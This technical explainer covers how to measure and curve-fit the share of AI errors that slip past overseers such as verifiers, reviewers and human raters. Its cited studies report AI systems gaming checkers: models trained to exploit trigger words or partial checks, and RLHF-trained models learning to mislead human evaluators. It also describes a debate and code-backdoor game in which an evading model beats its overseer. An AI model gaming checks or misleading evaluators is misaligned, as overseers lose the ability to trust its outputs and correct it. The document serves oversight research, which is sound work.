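# Estimating whether undetected AI errors fall to zero or level off: curve fitting for oversight-gap trajectories

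## What an oversight-gap trajectory is and what its limit would show

An oversight-gap trajectory is a series of measurements of how many of an AI system's errors get past its *overseer*, meaning whoever or whatever judges the system's outputs and accepts or rejects them. The overseer may be a person reading a proposed code change, a second model grading the first one's answers, or a suite of automatic tests. Analysts take the measurements at several points as the system trains for longer, the overseer gets more time, or the models get bigger. No overseer catches every error, and analysts fit curves to the measurements to estimate whether the missed errors would eventually disappear or settle at a level that more of the same effort cannot lower. People who pay for the checking can use the answer to decide whether to buy more of it or a different kind.

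### Counting what gets through

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 200 of them are wrong. The overseer rejects 150 of the wrong ones and accepts the other 50. It also rejects 40 correct outputs.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Correct outputs | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

The *raw error rate* q is the share of all outputs that are wrong before any check (200 of 1,000, or 20%). The *miss rate* β is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts (50 of 200, or 25%). The *undetected-error rate* u is the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted (50 of 1,000, or 5%), so u = q × β. To fill in the table, someone must judge whether each output is wrong without showing the overseer the verdict, and getting trustworthy verdicts is a separate task.

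In the "Accepted" column, 50 of 810 outputs are wrong, about 6.2%. This is the error rate for a user who receives only accepted outputs, and it can rise while u falls. If extra checks reject a larger share of good outputs than of bad ones, fewer errors reach the user, but a larger fraction of what arrives is wrong. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works through such a case in a mathematical model where an answer is released only if every check accepts it. The share of released answers that were correct peaked at 78.7% with five checks and fell to 62.3% with twenty, although u went down at every step.

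Code review provides a real pair of rates. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review the same 90 agent-written patches to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The largest model, Opus 5.5, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at its low effort setting and 45% at high. By their count, about 16.7% of Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones. Multiplying that share by the acceptance rates gives an undetected-error rate of roughly 11% at low effort and 7.5% at high. These estimates are uncertain because, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the failing test checks.

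### The same data can show progress and decline

Because u is a product, it can fall while β rises. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models write solutions and the same 15 check them. On mathematics, one checker (Qwen2.5-72B) rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B, so its miss rate rose from 32% to 83%. The paper attributes this to the kinds of errors the models make. Weak models contradict themselves or get arithmetic wrong, which is easy to spot, whereas a strong model carries an early mistake through an otherwise coherent argument. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark with some of the same authors, reports a similar pattern for newer models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in the weakest model's solutions.

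Suppose the raw error rate (q) is 50% for the weak model and 10% for the strong one. The undetected-error rate (u) then falls from 16% to 8.3%, while the share of errors the overseer misses (β) rises from 32% to 83%. A chart of u would accurately show the problem roughly halved, and a chart of β would accurately show the overseer missing most errors. Because β grew by a factor of about 2.6 in this example, u falls whenever q shrinks by a larger factor.

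Which one to plot depends on the concern. Someone who bears the consequences of each bad output needs u, while someone asking whether the overseer still works needs β, especially if the remaining errors are rarer but more serious. An analyst who writes only "the oversight gap is shrinking" hasn't told the reader whether u or β is shrinking.

"Oversight gap" has other meanings too. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses it for how far a monitor's accuracy falls below the best its input permits. On a test of spotting leaked customer data, nine language-model monitors averaged 60.9% and a 20-line program scored 100%, a gap of 39.1 points. By this definition, a monitor that guesses at random has no gap when its input contains no evidence of the leak, even though it misses many leaks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the oversight needed minus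 the oversight achieved, which can widen because decisions have become more important, even if no more errors go undetected. One metric the paper proposes, the share of AI-generated research outputs with defects at each level of oversight, is close to the undetected-error rate.

### What changes along the horizontal axis

A trajectory over *training steps* follows one system as it learns, to see whether more training leaves more or fewer errors that the overseer misses. This is difficult because the overseer is often part of the training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic checker scores each answer and the system learns to produce whatever scores well, including wrong answers that the checker accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker mistakes. In one controlled arithmetic experiment it describes, the checker wrongly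 accepted answers containing the trigger word "python", and the trained model solved only 0.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 85.6% when trained with a clean checker. The review also notes that nearly all published error rates for checkers come from a fixed set of outputs, and that nobody has directly measured how often a system in training produces errors it can exploit. Part of its evidence that miss rates drift is the same drop from 68% to 17%, but that drop is between different models, so it is weaker evidence about successive stages of one model.

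The *oversight budget* is the effort spent on checking, measured in reviewer hours, checker tokens or number of checks. Along this axis, the outputs are fixed and only the scrutiny varies. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a model read 110 defective programs, all of which had passed the tests visible to their author, and counted a program as caught if any reading flagged a blocking fault. One reading caught 10.7% and eight caught 30.0%, so the miss rate fell from 89.3% to 70.0%. The eight readings also flagged 16.0% of correct programs. Dong calls those flags false positives, whereas Gupta and Joshi use the term for wrong answers that the checker accepts. As long as rejected work does not go back for revision, q is constant along this axis, and the curves for u and β have the same shape at different heights. On the other two axes q also changes, so the shapes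 can differ.

*Model scale* concerns what happens as models get bigger or more capable. A study must first specify whether the system, the overseer or both are growing, because these are different experiments. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) model oversight as a contest between an overseer and a system trying to evade it, and rate each side's skill as models improve. In a debate game, the overseer's skill rose with general ability while the evader's hardly changed. When the task was to hide or spot a backdoor in code, the evader gained more. These results are win rates in games, which are quite different from shares of ordinary errors, but they show that using bigger models on both sides need not favour either one.

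### Three places it could end

The undetected errors might *decline to zero*, as happens when the search is finite. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reviewing model looked for planted errors in drafts about company statements and could look up one line of a statement at a time. It caught none with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine, because nine lookups covered every line. Elsewhere, a decline to zero is often an assumption. For example, the model of verification cost in *NOVA* (2026) assumes that wrong acceptances shrink as a power of the computing effort, with no floor above zero.

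If the decline really does go to zero, enough of the same oversight will reach any target, but the amount needed can be very large. Han compares two cases in which half of all answers start out correct and each check misses 30% of errors on average. If the checks are independent, ten of them leave about 0.0006% of accepted answers wrong. If they tend to miss the same errors (a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on one wrong answer), ten leave 1.8%. Both error rates approach zero as checks are added, but only the first gets close with a realistic number of checks.

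The second possibility is *decline to a floor*. This overseer may be unable to catch some errors, however often it checks. If they make up 10% of the wrong outputs, β cannot go below 10%, and in the table above u cannot go below 2%. Past some point, further checks of the same kind are not worth running. Better options are to find an overseer with different blind spots (another model family, a tool that runs the code, a source of evidence the first one lacked) or to reduce q by improving the system itself. Dong found that twenty readings pooled across three model families caught 48.2% of the defective programs, compared with 30.0% for eight readings by one model. However, the pooled set had more readings as well as more variety, and flags on correct code rose to 36.0%.

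The decision should account for such side effects whichever way the curve is going. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a second round of review raised the number of real errors found per item from 2.64 to 3.03, and the number of spurious ones, which someone then has to read, from 5.23 to 8.47.

*The gap could also grow*. Extra checks cannot cause this if an output must pass every one of them, since another check can only reject more outputs. The risk is on the other two axes, where the system changes and the overseer may not keep up. Engels and colleagues calculate that when the system leads its first overseer by 400 points on a chess-style rating of general ability, oversight works 51.7% of the time in the debate game and 10.0% in the backdoor game, even with the best number of intermediate overseers. These success rates are lower for stronger systems. When the gap is growing, an acceptable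 rate of undetected errors today is a poor reason to leave oversight unchanged. Either the overseer has to improve along with the system, or someone has to restrict what the system may do unsupervised. A growing gap also has a limit, if only because no rate can exceed 100%.

### Asymptote, plateau and forecast

The floor in all this is an *asymptote*: the value a curve approaches as its horizontal coordinate grows without limit. If x stands for training steps, budget or model size, then saying that the undetected-error rate has floor c means

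u(x) → c as x → ∞.

A curve has the limit c if, for any tolerance, however small, there is a value of x beyond which the curve always stays within that tolerance of c. The limit can be zero. No data set can show that a curve stays near c forever, because every set of measurements stops at some largest x, and any number of curves can pass through the same points and separate afterwards.

Han uses 4,000 simulated wrong answers to show that the data may not reveal whether undetected errors have a floor. In one simulation, the checker always accepts the same tenth of the answers, so undetected errors level off at 10%. In the other, it accepts each answer in that tenth 97% of the time on each look, so repeated looks eventually catch every error. After five looks at each answer, the two sets of results were almost indistinguishable. Telling them apart took fifty looks, and real measurements would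 be messier.

A *plateau* is a stretch of the observed data that looks flat, and it can appear even when there is no floor. (Gupta and Joshi use the word differently, for training runs where true performance stalls while the checker's score keeps rising.) Dong also tried an auditor from the same vendor as the model that wrote the programs, and its curve flattened, with the eighth reading adding 0.23 percentage points. But that auditor ran at a setting that makes a model answer almost identically each time, and its verdict varied across readings on only 3 of the 110 programs, so eight readings gave little more information than one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) checks proofs by breaking them into smaller and smaller pieces. The share of wrong proofs it rejected rose and then levelled off as the permitted depth increased. For many of the proofs, the splitting had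 already stopped before the limit, so a higher limit added no extra checking.

In the lookup experiment, the miss rate was 100% with no lookups, 68% with one and 52% with three. An exponential curve with a floor fits all three points exactly and levels off at about 50%, but the true miss rate at nine lookups was zero.

A *forecast at a stated horizon* claims less than a floor does. For example, one might predict the miss rate after sixteen readings, which anyone can test by doing sixteen readings. A later measurement clearly below a claimed floor would refute that floor, but no measurement can confirm one. The forecast is often more useful too, because operators can only run a finite number of checks. The miss rates in Han's two worlds eventually differ by 10 percentage points, but after ten checks they differ by less than three, which may be close enough for an operator who can only run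 ten.

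## Measuring errors that the overseer missed

An overseer's log records which outputs it accepted and which it rejected. In the worked example of 1,000 outputs, the log would show 810 acceptances and 190 rejections, but not which 50 of the accepted outputs were wrong. The same log could result from a much higher undetected-error rate (u). If 400 of the outputs were wrong instead of 200, and the overseer caught 160 of them and also rejected 30 correct ones, the log would still show 190 rejections, but u would be 24% instead of 5%.

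Tracking the rejection rate in the log over time doesn't help much, because the rate falls both when the system makes fewer errors and when its errors become harder to spot. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The developers had wired the gate to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks, but never to the language model that graded the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, that model noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed them all. Reading everything an overseer wrote down is therefore worthwhile before paying for new labels, although the notes are only the overseer's own judgment.

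### Two possibilities, one log

A more complete log would not solve the problem, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They assume a log that contains every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients, and lacks only independent information about correctness. They also assume that the automatic checker never rejects a correct answer, so only accepted answers are in doubt.

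The proof compares an assignment of correctness in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some accepted answers are wrong. The training run is the same under both, with the same initial model, checker and random draws.

1. The two logs start out identical.
2. If they are identical up to some step, the next step is identical too. The training procedure depends only on the log and the random draws, so it produces the same prompt and the same answer. The checker gives the same verdict, and the model receives the same update. By induction, the logs never differ.
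3. A monitor that reads only the log must therefore reach the same conclusion in both cases. If it raises an alarm, it is wrong under the first assignment. If it stays silent, it is wrong under the second.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not reveal which ones. For any monitor and any accepted answer, there is a way of labeling the accepted answers right or wrong that fits the log and makes the monitor wrong about that answer at least half the time. Undetected errors could stay at zero or climb steadily and produce the same log.

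The result rules out a guarantee that holds for every assignment compatible with the log. A monitor may still work on some tasks, because people who understand a task can often exclude some assignments. For example, they know that a program that prints the expected test results without computing anything is wrong even if it passes. The argument also holds if the checker rejects some correct answers, since that only adds possibilities.

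Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the earlier ones. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, so the undetected-error rate was about 97%. The researchers designed the task to make this exploit easy, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

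### Tasks with a hidden answer key

Measuring undetected errors requires *reference labels*, which are verdicts on correctness made independently of the overseer and hidden from it. The easiest way to get them is to use tasks with known answers. The overseer judges each output without seeing the answers, and the analyst then compares its verdicts with them.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) used this design to study a way of saving money on AI systems. A small "student" model answers each question, a verifier accepts or rejects the answer, and a "teacher" model replaces the rejected ones. The researchers then fine-tune the student on the replacements and repeat the process. In the main run, the student had 7 billion parameters and answered school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The verifier saw the problem and the student's working but not the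 correct answer.

The error rate of the delivered answers stayed near 3% in every round when judged by the verifier, but ranged from 14% to 32% when judged by the answer key. A student that received no further training stayed near 13%, so the training was making the student worse, and this did not show in the verifier's figures. The study used only one training seed, and the round-to-round changes could differ in another run, but the seed is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 11 percentage points. The delivered answers also include the teacher's replacements, some of which are wrong, so 14–32% is an upper limit on u. The paper's further claim that undetected errors level off at a floor rests on theory and simulation.

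The overseer can also be a person, as in an early example, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, and compared their verdicts with hidden labels. People accepted more of the model's wrong outputs after it was trained with RLHF.

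| Task | Miss rate before RLHF | Miss rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves out errors that only one version made. The study shows that a miss rate can rise during training, but not whether it then levels off or keeps rising, because each row has only two points and both curves would fit them equally well. Choosing between the curves would have required measurements at several checkpoints (saved versions of the model) during training.

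The main weakness of answer keys is that they exist mostly for tasks that are easy to check, while oversight often matters most for tasks that are hard to check. Rajput and colleagues use mathematics as a stand-in for less clear-cut work and did not test their method on code review or long factual claims. Checking solutions against a key with only final answers also misses bad reasoning that leads to the right answer.

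### Planted errors

Without an answer key, an experimenter can insert known errors and count how many the overseer catches. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this with an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience reviewed the AI's scores. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some scores had been changed by two points or more. Of the planted errors, 26 were valid. An expert caught an error if they rated their agreement with the changed score at 1 or 2 out of 5.

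| Size of planted error | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 71% |
| 3 points | 41% | 59% |
| 4 points | 55% | 45% |
| All | 44% | 56% |

The experts also objected to 10% of the scores that were roughly right.

The overall miss rate of 56% depends on the sizes of the errors the researchers planted. The AI's original scores differed from the reference score in 47% of cases, but by two points or more in only 8%. Roughly five in six of its natural errors were smaller than the smallest planted one, and the experts would probably have missed a larger share of those. The researchers also discarded planted errors when the experts had no clear consensus or when spotting the error required outside knowledge, which probably removed some of the harder cases. Another weakness is that one researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments.

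Direct comparisons also suggest that planted errors are easier to catch. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve language models review code that describes computer hardware. For 42 designs, the test included both a real bug, written by a code-generating model, and a planted one, made by changing a single operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). This may be because a swapped operator stands out, while a real bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. Every system tested in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which covers reviews of scientific papers, also did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test with 100 planted errors, found omissions the hardest to catch. The paper notes that natural errors may be distributed quite differently from its planted ones, which were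 spread evenly over categories.

The system's own errors change during training, but a fixed set of planted errors does not. The set can therefore show whether the overseer has become better or worse, but not whether the system's errors have become subtler, which is the pattern Zhou and colleagues found in stronger models. The trajectory for planted errors would have the right shape, though at the wrong height, if they were always easier to catch than the system's own errors by the same factor. Planted errors also measure only the miss rate (β). The raw error rate (q) must be estimated separately, because the experimenter decides how many errors to plant.

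### Random expert audits

In an audit, experts carefully check a random sample of real outputs, so no artificial errors are needed. If the overseer accepts a share a of all outputs, and a share e of the accepted outputs is wrong, then u = a × e. In the worked example, u is 81% × 6.2%, or 5%. Estimating β also requires auditing rejected outputs, because β is the ratio of accepted errors to all errors.

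Outputs can have different chances of being sampled, as long as those chances are known. An analyst might audit more of the outputs on which the overseer seemed unsure, then count each error found as one divided by that output's chance of selection. Moya and colleagues use this weighting to correct training with audit results. They point out that the estimate leaves out outputs with no chance of selection, and that small chances produce noisy results. One error found in an output with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 errors. A partial audit can still help a lot. In their digit task, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers and using the results in training raised correctness to 95.2%.

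Audits are expensive when errors are rare. If 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, 300 expert reviews will turn up three errors on average. Experts also miss errors. One video in the *EduPanel* study placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all twelve experts accepted the explanation on their first viewing, although the AI judge flagged it. Wen and colleagues warn that outputs that mislead evaluators can also mislead developers who spot-check a few examples.

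A second reviewer can remove false alarms. In one batch, Zhang and colleagues followed the first review with an attempt to refute each finding, and confirmed 85 of 147 suspected problems. But a second reviewer who looks only at the first one's findings won't find errors that the first one missed.

### How faulty labels create a false floor

Whatever their source, some reference labels will be wrong. Let s be the labels' *sensitivity*, the chance that a wrong output gets the label "wrong", and let f be their *specificity*, the chance that a correct output gets the label "correct". If the true share of wrong outputs among the accepted ones is e, the measured share m is

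m = s·e + (1 − f)(1 − e).

The first term counts wrong outputs that the labels identify, and the second counts correct outputs that the labels wrongly condemn. Solving for e gives

e = (m + f − 1) / (s + f − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models.

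Suppose s = 0.95 and f = 0.98, and the labels mark 4% of accepted outputs as wrong. The corrected share is 0.02 / 0.93, or about 2.2%, so nearly half of the measured rate comes from faulty labels. The same labels would distort a declining trajectory as follows.

| True error among accepted outputs | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 11.3% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

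The true error rate falls to zero, but the measured rate levels off at 2%. A curve fitted to the bottom row would have a floor that comes entirely from the labels. With these values, m = 0.02 + 0.93e, so the labels multiply the true error rate by 0.93 and add 1 − f, which is 0.02. Any measured floor close to 1 − f is therefore suspect.

Subtracting the false floor requires a precise value of f, which is hard to get. If an analyst tests the labelling process on 100 outputs known to be correct and it passes 98 of them, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 93% to 99.8%, so the false floor could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to account for this uncertainty. Its classifier had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The analysis randomly redrew the sensitivity, the specificity and the sample of papers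 10,000 times, and recalculated the corrected share each time.

The correction also becomes unstable when s + f − 1 is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. In the extreme case of the ordering agent's quality gate, which flagged nothing, s = 0 and f = 1. The denominator is then zero, so no correction can recover the true rate from the gate's labels.

Using the same s and f at every checkpoint assumes that the labels work equally well throughout. Suppose the true error among accepted outputs stays at 5%, but the errors become subtler and s drops from 0.95 to 0.60. The measured share then falls from 6.7% to 4.9%. Correcting the later figure with the old s gives 3.1%, which looks like a substantial improvement even though the true error is still 5%. Analysts can check for this problem by testing the labels on outputs from both early and late checkpoints.

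Label mistakes can also be concentrated among the accepted outputs. While building his hardware test, Mahmud found six supposedly buggy designs that were functionally equivalent to the correct versions and failed only because of simulator quirks. They made up 5% of the 120 designs labelled buggy but half of the apparent misses, because reviewers were right to accept them. With those labels, even a perfect reviewer would have appeared to miss 5% of the bugs. Before he removed the six designs, most models appeared to miss 30–50% of one generator's bugs. Afterwards, nine of the twelve models missed none of that generator's remaining bugs.

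It makes sense, then, to recheck every apparent miss by hand. But rechecking only those outputs can lower the estimate but not raise it, so the analyst should also recheck a random sample of the accepted outputs labeled correct.

### How far chance can move one point

The measured error rate has sampling noise even when every label is correct. If the true rate is p and the analyst checks n independent outputs, the number of errors found follows a binomial distribution, and the measured rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 300 outputs and a true rate of 3%, the standard error is about one percentage point. Finding nine errors in 300 outputs gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.6% to 5.6%, so a drop from 3% to 2% between two checkpoints could easily be due to chance. Halving the standard error requires four times as many outputs.

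The noise is worse for β because only the wrong outputs count towards n. Rajput and colleagues tested students of increasing size on 300 problems each, and the largest got only 67 wrong. For the three largest students, the intervals for β ran from roughly 35% to 65%, too wide to show whether the miss rate was still rising. The number of errors also shrinks as a system improves during training. If 2,000 outputs contain 400 errors at the first checkpoint and 40 at the last, and β is 25% at both, its standard error grows from about 2 points to about 7. The measurements are therefore least precise at the end of the trajectory, where a floor would appear.

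When an audit finds no errors, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is misleading. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. Zero errors in 300 audited outputs is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. Zhang and colleagues apply the rule to the gate that caught none of 23 defects, and conclude that it might still catch up to 13% of such defects. An analyst should plot a zero count with its upper limit, because a zero plotted alone looks like evidence that the errors have disappeared.

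These formulas assume that the outputs are independent. Ten scores for the same video are not independent, so the *EduPanel* study calculated its intervals by resampling whole videos. The formulas also leave out variation between training runs, which can't be measured by adding test items.

### Keeping the comparison the same

A trajectory is useful only if its points measure the same thing. Rajput and colleagues kept the verifier's model version, prompt, temperature and random seed constant, and tested every round on problems they never used for training. Any change in the verifier's verdicts then had to come from the student's answers.

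Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy as a reviewer. Mahmud ran the same hardware reviews with two prompts, one that asked for the verdict first and one that told the model to trace the logic and give its reasons before the verdict. The second prompt raised the accuracy of three models by 11 to 16 percentage points, mostly because they rejected fewer correct designs. Making that change halfway through a trajectory could produce a jump that looks like a change in the system. When a change is unavoidable, such as when a provider withdraws a model, running the old and new overseers on the same checkpoint shows how much of the jump comes from the switch.

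Testing every checkpoint on the same items removes differences in difficulty between samples, but it also makes the errors at different checkpoints correlated. Studies with human overseers need an extra precaution because people remember what they have seen. Wen and colleagues showed each person a question only once and did not say which version of the model had answered it.

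## Choosing a curve from how errors come to be caught

Some formulas an analyst might fit to a trajectory always approach zero, while others include a floor as a parameter to estimate. Choosing a formula for convenience can therefore decide whether undetected errors appear to fall to zero or level off before anyone looks at the data. It is safer to start from how errors come to be caught or corrected, work out what curve that process would produce, and ask whether the process is plausible for the system being studied.

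In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) review decades of work on how a model's error on new data changes with the number of training examples. They find support for both power laws and exponentials, but no universal shape, and they recommend that for many problems the fitted formula should allow the error to level off above zero. They studied ordinary error, which may behave differently from the errors that an overseer misses.

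### The same chance for every error

Suppose every remaining error has the same chance p of removal at each step. "Removal" can mean that training stops the system from making the error, or that another reading catches it. A share 1 − p of the errors survives one step, (1 − p)² survives two, and (1 − p)ᵗ survives t. Writing k for −ln(1 − p) turns this into e^(−kt). If removable errors start at height a, and c is the rate of errors that no step removes, then

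u(t) = c + a·e^(−kt).

With p = 10%, the part above the floor, u − c, halves every 6.6 steps. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, u − c falls in a straight line.

The derivation assumes that the chance of catching an error is the same at every step and for every error. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, tested the first assumption on models solving olympiad mathematics problems. If each block of 200,000 output tokens gives an unsolved problem the same chance p of being solved, the share solved after K blocks is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. They estimated p for each problem from short attempts and predicted how many of 171 long attempts would have succeeded at each point. The typical prediction error was 2.4 attempts for GPT-5.5 but 7.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. An unfinished attempt by Opus often contained a workable idea that needed more computation to become a proof,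 so the next block did not start from scratch. Measuring separately how long Opus took to finish a proof after receiving the key idea cut the error to 2.9. The experiment was about solving problems, but an overseer halfway through tracing a bug also has partial progress to build on.

The assumption that all errors are equally likely to be caught fails in Dong's audit of defective programs. One reading caught 10.7% of them. If each program had the same independent chance of being caught at every reading, eight readings would have missed 0.893⁸, or about 40%, but they missed 70%. The later readings mostly flagged programs that earlier ones had already flagged, as one would expect if some defects are much harder to see than others.

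### When some errors are harder than others

Suppose there are 100 errors: 50 easy ones, each with a 50% chance of removal per step, and 50 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. The first step removes 27.5% of all the errors. After five steps, almost all the remaining errors are hard, and the sixth step removes 6.7% of those remaining. Each group declines exponentially, but the percentage of all remaining errors removed per step falls because the easy errors are removed faster.

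When errors span a range of difficulties, the total remaining can follow a power law. Suppose each error has a removal rate μ, so it survives to time t with probability e^(−μt), and the rates follow a gamma distribution, which can be sharply peaked or widely spread. Its density is proportional to μ^(b−1)·e^(−τμ), where b and τ set the shape and spread. Averaging the survival probability over this distribution takes three steps.

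1. Multiplying the density by e^(−μt) changes e^(−τμ) into e^(−(τ+t)μ) and leaves the rest alone.
2. The integral of μ^(b−1)·e^(−τμ) over all rates is proportional to τ^(−b), so the new integral is proportional to (τ + t)^(−b).
3. The average is the ratio of the two, (τ/(τ + t))^b.

Starting from height a, the trajectory is therefore

u(t) = a·(1 + t/τ)^(−b).

The exponent b is the *decay exponent*. The average removal rate among the surviving errors at time t is b/(τ + t), which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The curve has no floor, though it can take a very long time to get near zero. Once t is much larger than τ, the curve is close to a straight line on a log-log chart.

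Dong's results illustrate how slow this can be. Setting τ = 1 and b = 0.163 gives a miss rate of 89.3% after one reading and 69.9% after eight, almost exactly what he measured. By that formula, lowering the miss rate from 70% to 35% would take about 630 readings. Two points cannot confirm a formula with two adjustable numbers, so the 630 figure is not a forecast.

*Power laws of learning and forgetting* proves the gamma result for students who learn at different speeds, and proves that no other distribution of rates gives exactly this curve. The average still approaches a power law, with exponent 1, if the rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum or follow the right half of a bell curve centred on zero. In the long run only the slowest rates matter. If every error has at least some minimum removal rate above zero, the total must eventually fall at least as fast as an exponential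 with that rate, and if some errors have a rate of zero, the total has a floor.

### Are power laws just a product of averaging?

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether a power curve or an exponential better describes how people improve with practice. Many researchers accepted a "power law of practice", in which performance improves as a power of the number of trials. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) objected that the law came from averaging people together. They reanalysed 40 data sets covering 475 people, and, according to *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, an exponential described more than 80% of the individual cases better. The forgetting study found the same pattern in its own data on the sense of balance, where the power curve's error for individuals was on average 31% larger than the exponential's. The difference was negligible when one curve was fitted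 to all 921 measurements.

*Power laws of learning and forgetting* simulated learners who each followed a perfect exponential, averaged their curves, and fitted both an exponential and a power curve to the result. When learning rates varied widely, the power curve fit better once the average included more than a few learners.

Another complaint, which Anderson (1999) attributes to Heathcote and Mewhort, is that most attempts to fit power functions had left out the constant term, or floor, and that exponentials might do better with it included. An exponential that levels off above zero slows down more than a plain exponential can, and a power curve can approximate that slowdown. A fair comparison therefore includes a floor in both formulas or in neither.

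Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, accept that averaging had created the power law, but point out that power and exponential curves both assume steadily diminishing gains, which some learners clearly do not show. In a clear majority of the types of task studied, their results favoured a delayed exponential, in which the main improvement comes after a slow start.

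The dispute is less of a problem for someone studying oversight. The critics objected to using an average curve to describe how one person learns, but the undetected-error rate is already an average over many different errors, and the analyst usually wants to predict that average. A power law can do so correctly even if no single error follows it. The same averaging can happen within one learner. A student learning easy and hard words may show a power curve for the vocabulary as a whole. Hasan and colleagues cite Schaeffer and others (2025), who make this argument about AI models. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with repeated attempts, but the total across problems follows a power law.

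The average stops being reliable when the mix of errors changes. A curve fitted while the system wrote short scripts reflects how hard errors in short scripts are to catch, and may not hold once the system starts writing long ones. Analysts can test the mixture explanation by splitting the errors into groups of similar difficulty and checking whether the decline in each group is closer to exponential than the overall decline.

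A good power-law fit does not establish that some errors are harder to catch than others, because other processes can produce the same curve. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models people who repeatedly attempt something and reuse the best parts of earlier attempts. If nobody learns from past attempts, the chance of an unbroken run of failures shrinks exponentially with its length. If everyone draws on all past attempts, the room for improvement shrinks as a power law in the number of attempts, even though the model has no easy or hard cases.

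### Errors that no step removes

A floor appears when some errors can never be removed. If these make up a share f of the initial errors, the trajectory is a constant c, equal to f times the starting rate, plus a declining curve for the rest. Either the exponential or the power curve can include this constant.

The choice of curve makes a large difference to the forecast. An exponential with a floor can start at 100% with no readings, pass through Dong's two miss rates, and level off at about 69%. A power curve without a floor passes almost exactly through the same points but predicts a miss rate of 47% after a hundred readings. A later stage of the analysis can address whether more data could separate the two. At this stage, the choice should depend on whether there is a reason to expect errors that the overseer can never catch.

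Rajput and colleagues offer such a reason for systems that learn from their overseer's rejections. In their loop, a verifier checks the student's answers, and the student retrains only on the teacher's replacements for the rejected ones. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts never enter the training data, so nothing directly corrects them.

To turn this into a formula, split the student's wrong answers into two groups. At the start, the verifier detects a share D₀ = q₀(1 − β₀) of all outputs as wrong and misses a share u₀ = q₀β₀. Each round of training removes a fraction r of the detectable errors. General improvement may spill over to the others, so let each detectable error removed also take g undetected ones with it. After t rounds,

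- the detectable errors are D₀(1 − r)ᵗ, which tends to zero;
- the undetected errors are q₀β₀ − g·D₀·(1 − (1 − r)ᵗ), which tends to q₀β₀ − g·D₀.

The second expression is an exponential with a floor. Since g cannot be negative here, the floor is at most q₀β₀, the undetected-error rate before training began.

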